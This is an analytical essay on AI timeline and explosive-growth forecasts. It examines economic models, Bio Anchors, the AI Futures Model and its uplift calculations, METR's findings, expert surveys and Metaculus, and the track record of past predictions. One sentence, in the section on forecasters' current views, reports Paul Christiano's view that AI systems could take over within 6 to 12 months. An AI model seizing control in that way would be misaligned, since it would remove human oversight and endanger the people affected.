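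Adding up progress across fields works for counting discoveries and for much of the original argument, which concerns dangers that could come from a single field, such as new weapons. It is less convincing as a forecast of how fast daily life would change, because a patient who needs a new drug can't use a century of progress in mathematics instead.

Political decisions would also be hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast, which would shrink the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. But elections would still happen on schedule and people would still need time to think, so technology could arrive much faster than institutions could decide how to use it.

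### How weak links slow growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea of bottlenecks to the whole economy. In their model, output requires many tasks, each done by machines or people, whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so a huge supply of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the scarcest ones, the "weak links".

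Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity σ, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so perfecting it would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also assume that half of all labour is cognitive work, the kind someone could do remotely at a computer. This work accounts for a third of output, and perfecting all of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

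That seems too low, partly because the calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. The elasticity also matters a lot. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple even if no one changed jobs.

#### Two histories, two forecasts

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that machines got better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth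 since then would not have happened.

The model has a feedback loop, because automation produces more ideas and the ideas allow more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it once with the record of private business as a whole and once as if every industry improved like the computer industry:

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
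| Economic growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040 |
| Explosive growth | Not this century | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had never accelerated. Even in the second, the explosion takes about 40 years, because the tasks that machines haven't yet learned keep limiting growth.

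The calibration is less reliable than it may appear from these figures. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, the lower estimate of the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The computer case also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the real rate. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) noted in May that American growth was still average three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. If machines everywhere did not begin improving like computers until 2030, the explosion would come closer to 2070.

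### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a more dramatic conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews arguments about whether AI could raise world growth roughly tenfold. They identify three ways this could happen, including AI workers restoring Kremer's feedback loop between output and ideas, and the AI workforce growing much faster than any human population.

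Their third argument requires only rapid automation, not a feedback loop. Suppose automating nearly all work would eventually make output ten times as large. Growth would average 33% a year if this increase took eight years and 6% if it took forty.

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers nine objections to the case for explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and judges most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident it will happen.

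In 2025 both helped build GATE, an Epoch AI model in which investment in computing power lets AI take over a growing share of tasks. That year Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work, not research. If so, MacAskill and Moorhouse are focusing on the wrong part of the economy when they focus on research.

#### The last tasks

Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth if machines eventually do every task. The two forecasts differ in how soon machines take over the last essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti base that pace on past automation, while Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would follow if AI could do nearly all human work, regardless of how long people took to automate earlier tasks.

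The remaining tasks might include rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class, or helping a patient with dementia through the night. If such tasks made up 5% of the economy and machines perfected everything else, the weak-links formula would make output about 3.6 times as large. If that increase took ten years, output would grow by almost 14% a year on average. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%. Weak links could therefore prevent explosive growth from continuing indefinitely but still allow a decade of very fast growth.

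Knowing when Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive is therefore not enough to predict when growth would explode, because its definition leaves out in-person jobs. A forecaster also needs a date for robots that can do physical work cheaply, and a view about which jobs people will insist that humans do. Jones and Tonetti's historical data can't soon show whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% to people, because in the private-business case growth looks almost the same for the next 75 years either way.

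### How quickly is AI spreading now?

In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each stage of a technology's spread to a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods, uplift studies measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics show whether organisations have adapted.

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is a large increase in capability in thirteen months, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many clients now give such projects to AI.

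Revenue is better evidence of use because customers have to pay. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), almost three times as much as a year before. Their combined revenue grew more than fivefold but is still only about 0.1% of world output. Crafts estimates that income from steam engines was also about 0.1% of British output between 1760 and 1800, and did not pass 1% until the mid-nineteenth century. If AI revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 1% of world output in about a year and a half.

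AI companies' revenue may not keep growing that fast. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat in October and November. Revenue also includes spending on experiments that customers may abandon, and it is a poor measure of whether a company has reorganised its work. Still, the growth so far is evidence against the idea that AI must spread as slowly as steam did.

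The economic statistics Thompson cites fit the slow view, with American unemployment still under 5% in May 2026. He adds that employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform them within five years. This is good evidence against recent AI replacing workers very rapidly, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job without supervision, which the forecasts of explosive growth assume.

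Scientists are a useful test case because they have taken up AI quickly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog may partly reflect better ideas. Still, the pattern fits Benjamin Jones's model, in which AI speeds up some research tasks but not others, so ideas accumulate faster than experiments can test them.

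## Which assumptions drive the dates that forecasting models give?

Most forecasting models project a growing quantity forward until it reaches a threshold at which the modeller expects a milestone. The date depends on the quantity's current value, its growth rate and where the modeller sets the threshold. The best-known early model based its threshold on biology.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when somebody could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used comparisons with living things, which she called biological anchors. Training might take as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, or as much as evolution needed to produce that brain. Other anchors combined the size of the brain or the genome with a guess about how far ahead the AI would have to plan.

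According to a review by Epoch AI, the estimates ran from 10^24 operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution anchor. OpenAI had used roughly 10^23 to train GPT-3. Cotra weighted the anchors and compared the result with the computation people could afford, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031.

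Most of the assumptions about affordable computation have held up well. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, and that AI has improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as she expected. But algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, while she expected it to grow by about 30%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

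If growth is constant, a trillionfold gap takes 21.6 years to close at the slower rate and 11.7 at the faster one. A requirement ten times larger adds only 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. The strange-looking anchors therefore mattered less than the growth rate, which attracted much less attention. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

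Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a poor reference class. She relied mainly on the ImageNet data that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it as directly as at a simple benchmark. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the ImageNet task was an easy one. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

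This doesn't show that the anchors were right. Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so we don't know how much computation it takes.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model also uses effective compute, but bases its threshold on the performance of AI systems instead of on brains. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the first version, which has three stages.

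As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks, until it reaches the Automated Coder threshold. Faster coding lets an AI company run experiments sooner. Meanwhile, the AI's research taste improves, so the company learns more from each experiment. When that taste matches the best human researcher's, the AI is a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the last stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving itself.

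Throughout, better AI speeds up software research, which raises effective compute and improves the AI further. This feedback weakens as ideas get harder to find and experiments have to wait for chips. With Lifland's median settings, research taste alone couldn't sustain an explosion, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter.

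The model treats abilities outside AI research very roughly, so its dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are less reliable than its dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often dispute the step from the second to the first, because AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research can't resolve this disagreement about other fields.

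### Three ways to set the threshold

At first the project set the Automated Coder threshold using METR's time horizons. This requires guessing how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs and what shape the trend will take. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the doublings to speed up eventually, though it is hard to say when. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) reports that changing only the number that controls this speed-up can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

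The other guesses are also easy to change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. If the horizon starts at one hour and the doubling time stays constant, reaching three working years (6,000 hours) takes 69 months with a 5.5-month doubling time. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months cuts this by 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts it by another six.

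In August 2026 the project added two alternatives. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses what the company's revenue will be when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company keeps for its own research. The forecasters expected growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. A twentyfold increase would take 16 months at tenfold growth and 22 months at fivefold.

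They prefer the other alternative, which uses coding uplift. We can say fairly well how much uplift an Automated Coder should provide, and the forecast depends less on whether the trend bends upwards. But nobody has measured uplift well.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weak support because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and they share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

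### The uplift calculation

The simplest version needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to coding speed, so the calculation uses uplift minus one, the gain from AI. If this gain grows exponentially, the wait is

doubling time × log₂((uplift at the threshold − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the threshold at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, this takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The table changes one number at a time:

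| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift at the threshold | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 months | December 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | 20 | 5 months | August 2028 |
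| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |

The threshold matters least. Moving it from 10 to 32, which is the full model's median, delays the date by only nine months.

The starting uplift matters most if it could be close to 1. METR's February 2026 follow-up gives a range of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. The gain (the uplift minus 1) is five times larger at the top of that range than at the bottom, which brings the date forward by almost a year. Between 1.7, Greenblatt's private estimate for research work as a whole, and 4, the result of Anthropic's staff survey, the date moves by less than a year. Over that more plausible range, the doubling time matters most, moving the date by about a year and a half. It also determines how much errors in the other assumptions shift the date, since each extra doubling adds 3.6 months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

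The doubling time rests on very little data. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

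Kokotajlo argues that steady exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the growth rate. But the result depends heavily on the earlier survey. If the true uplift then was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 3.5. People probably can't tell whether AI makes them 25% or 50% faster.

The range is much wider when the inputs vary together. The staff's figure of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months give May 2027, while a figure of 1.2 and a doubling time of eight months give early 2031.

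### Does a simpler model give similar dates?

Kwa's alternative to the full AI Futures Model has eight inputs instead of 33. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and the tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up the research. METR gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. Kwa deliberately made some cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all the work.

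Kwa's date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and on how much effective compute has to grow to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range for that growth is 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 steps of that size, which would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years if effective compute kept growing at the model's initial rate of about 13-fold a year. Both inputs concern how progress turns into useful research, which forecasters can't measure with a benchmark.

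Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That conclusion seems too strong. Many of his inputs are educated guesses taken from other timeline models, so we should expect some agreement between the models. He also doubts that he can test his model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

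### The dispute over the AI 2027 models

In 2025 a blogger writing as titotal published a long critique of the timeline models behind AI 2027. One of the main objections was that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the result and that there was too little evidence for that shape.

The shape of the growth curve matters because it determines how much an error about today's AI changes the forecast date. Suppose the time horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 2,000 hours in 34 months and becomes infinite in 50. If the true starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, under four seconds, it would reach 2,000 hours in 44 months, a delay of only 10 months. With a constant doubling time of five months, the same error would add more than four years.

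Lifland released a revised model while titotal was still working on the critique. The revision dealt with some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still applied. The AI Futures Model, released in December, kept the accelerating curve as its central assumption, on the grounds that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't show that this will happen within a few years.

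They did find serious faults in their old work. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
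| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a programming error exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Using a plain exponential in the old model would have moved its date only to September 2028. So titotal was right to distrust the model, but the largest correction was to the effect of automation, not the shape of the curve.

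If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, the corrected model then erred in the opposite direction. The largest correction had reduced the expected speed-up from partly automated research, but METR's figures imply that by the autumn of 2026 this speed-up was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Fixing a model's known faults therefore won't necessarily make its next forecast more accurate. This doesn't vindicate the old model, though, since errors can produce a roughly correct date by luck.

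### The November 2026 results

METR's figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive of the project's distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates, this time for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Median or central date |
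|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the capabilities index and the uplift gained per point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

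The first estimate is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. It assumes that the recent fast pace continues without accelerating further. The same method would give a later date if it assumed the slower pace of earlier years. Most of the methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than it seems.

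The forecasters got the February date by running the model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Under the August distribution, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 would have had a speed-up that large. The remaining runs are unusual in other ways too. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it needed little further improvement.

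Filtering on one number treats that number as certain. Suppose 4% of runs really have such a speed-up, and METR would certainly have detected it in those. If METR would also have reported one by mistake in 5% of the other runs, the chance that the speed-up is real is about 45%. If the error rate is 20%, the chance is about 17%. Filtering assumes that the error rate is zero, even though METR's own plausible range for Anthropic's overall pace is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

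The low starting probability may also be the mistake. If the August model was wrong about how much AI speeds up research, we should expect a rare result from it. The few runs that match may then do so for the wrong reasons, and their predictions for 2027 deserve less trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

A single measurement also doesn't show the rate of change. When the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because many of the runs that matched only in November had been accelerating even faster. Repeated measurements would therefore help more than a very precise figure for one month.

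The surviving runs imply that AI had a median researcher's research taste in September. Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research that support this, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste. But those tests used tasks with checkable answers, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so the implication is still doubtful.

Tadepalli disputes the 1.7 itself. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. He thinks extra growth is very likely, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. However, METR's split already includes a factor of about 1.2 for causes other than AI. Extra computing power would lower the 1.7 substantially only if other large causes also contributed, or if computing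 power had grown even faster than in his example.

His other argument uses a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this fits an uplift of about 1.3 per researcher and a speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12 for research as a whole. But by his account, the survey compared the best agents with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with having no AI. The figures therefore leave out what researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, and Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was probably higher.

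February 2027 is best read as the date that follows if both the 1.7 figure and the model's account of automation are correct. The simpler extrapolations are a better guide because they don't depend on that account of automation. Even so, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) warns against reacting too strongly to one report, because small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

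### What would a deliberate delay change?

The project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown in AI development, but it didn't make this clear until August 2026. Before then, its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The forecasters now predict what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

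The effect of a slowdown on these dates depends on which work it slows. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the delayed training run can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime.

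A waiting period before a company may use each new model for AI research has a larger effect, because it weakens the feedback loop directly. Lifland gives these median delays, all with high uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

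The later milestone moves further because the wait applies again to each new generation of AI. The second row also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could use some improvements immediately would lose less time.

These delays are smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts. In the uplift calculation, lowering the starting uplift from 2 to 1.7 moves the date by over two and a half months, more than the longer waiting period adds before a Superhuman AI Researcher. But an estimate of a delay compares two runs with the same inputs, so an error in the starting uplift affects both dates and partly cancels out. A wrong assumption about how much AI research depends on the newest models would not cancel out, because that dependence is why a waiting period causes a delay.

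## What do forecasters expect now, and how well have they done?

Forecasters who have read the same METR report still give dates many years apart, partly because they are predicting different milestones. Lifland and colleagues published their latest dates on 10 November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on 27 November. Patel gave his own in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, explained his views in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

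| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
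| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about whether better software alone could sustain an explosion on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to consider that likely within three years. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research soon, and thinks the resulting progress would fix other weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn. Both accept that the gap between 20% and 50% isn't huge, so Erdil's median of 2040 leaves room for dramatic change before then.

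Paul Christiano is more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is a statement about what could happen, so it can't be compared directly with a median forecast.

The sceptics mostly dispute what the trends mean and don't offer a rival date. Naam objects to extrapolating benchmark results to real research, and Gary Marcus has called AI 2027 a work of fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects on society to take decades, which would be compatible with capable AI arriving fairly early. Alexander forecasts the arrival of capable AI and its effects separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three years.

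### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Larger groups give later dates. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, 738 researchers had put the 50% date at 2060.

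The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

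The experts' 50% date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, based on interpolation between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065. The question's wording also means that respondents are predicting the panel's future opinion, which could lag behind the technology. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier question of this type after titotal criticised it.

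In late July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a platform where anyone can make forecasts, was 8 November 2030. In February it had been April 2033, according to a copy stored by Longterm Wiki. About 1,800 people had contributed. Metaculus settles the question with a list of tests that includes assembling a model car, so a system would need some robotics to pass, but passing would be weak evidence that AI could do most jobs.

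Metaculus has an easier question about a "weakly general" system, and its median has moved back and forth:

| Forecast made | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 1,554 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | About 1,700 |
| 26 July 2026 | September 2027 | About 1,800 |

The last change moved the date almost ten months earlier in five weeks. In early 2020 the median was around 2051, judging by The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

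### How the question changes the answer

Researchers in the 2023 survey predicted that every occupation could be automated by 2116, 69 years after their date for machines being able to do every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. Both questions were about what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. But before answering the occupations question, respondents gave dates for four jobs, including surgeon, and thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case may have pushed their answers later. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

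The gap also appeared in 2016, when 352 researchers answered similar questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they expected AI to be able to do all tasks in about 45 years, but put the automation of all labour 122 years away.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was within given periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half when its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For all tasks, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Asking when something will be 90% likely may encourage people to assume that it will happen.

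This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change over time still seems real, because even the 34-year answer was earlier than the combined date from 2022. However, researchers' dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average over the same period, so their long-range dates apparently depend only loosely on what they expect AI to do next.

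### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts often enough to show how forecasters respond to evidence, but it has also changed the main milestone it forecasts. While the group was writing *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

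The December 2025 model came with later dates. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, described a move from 2027 to the early 2030s for autonomous coding. That exaggerates the delay because it compares the group's earlier most likely year, 2027, with its new medians. Lifland's median for the slightly easier Automated Coder moved from 2030 to early 2032.

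The group then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. The table shows medians, with Kokotajlo and colleagues the source for the first two rows:

| Forecast made | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | | |
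| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | | | 2027 | 2027 |

For the same milestone, Kokotajlo's median moved about a year earlier and Lifland's about three years earlier. Comparing Kokotajlo's November date for a Superhuman AI Researcher with his August date for an Automated Coder would hide his shift, because the two dates are almost the same. Over the longer period from April 2025 to August 2026, Lifland's forecast for coding hardly changed.

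### Good updating or overreaction?

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would match a quarter of the time. The later dates forecast in December 2025 came largely from correcting faults in the old model, so the reversal in 2026 doesn't show that the forecasters were simply reacting to the latest news.

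The November revision is large for the evidence behind it, at least in Lifland's case. In August he gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027. If that meant a 15% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, moving to 50% would require evidence almost six times as likely if that milestone was coming by then as if it wasn't. METR's report was the group's biggest single reason for the change, but it covers one company, and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions.

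But the result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast. Mowshowitz thinks many people were belatedly accepting what the labs had been saying for months, but also worries that some have gone too far.

The group's comparisons with its own scenario show how unstable the evidence is. In early 2026 it judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and in August it put the figure at 70% to 90%. In November it concluded that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. That contribution had earlier been one of the measures furthest behind. A critic at Second Thoughts noted that the group's earlier estimate put it at only 17% of what the scenario predicted.

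Uplift may really have grown very quickly, but nobody has measured it well, and the group had also revised its estimates of past uplift. An earlier date seems justified, but the evidence for treating 2027 as more likely than not is weaker. Kokotajlo was fairly cautious in the debate, calling full automation of AI research that year "slightly more likely than not".

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

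The best-known early predictions were far too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. But most of the audience members Donald Michie polled at a London lecture series in 1972 thought human-level AI would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019).

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This suggests that many people choose a date near enough to matter but too far away to test soon. The 2023 survey and the 2026 expert panel both have medians within that range, at 24 years ahead, but the 2016 survey's median was 45 years ahead. The paper also reported that experts' predictions resembled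 those of non-experts, but Katja Grace later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

More recent forecasts have often been too slow. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
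|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

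The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one large underestimate. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because it started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. But the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have given only $19.2 billion even from the more accurate figure of $6.4 billion.

We can't tell from these results whose long-range dates to trust. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be badly wrong about how much those scores matter.

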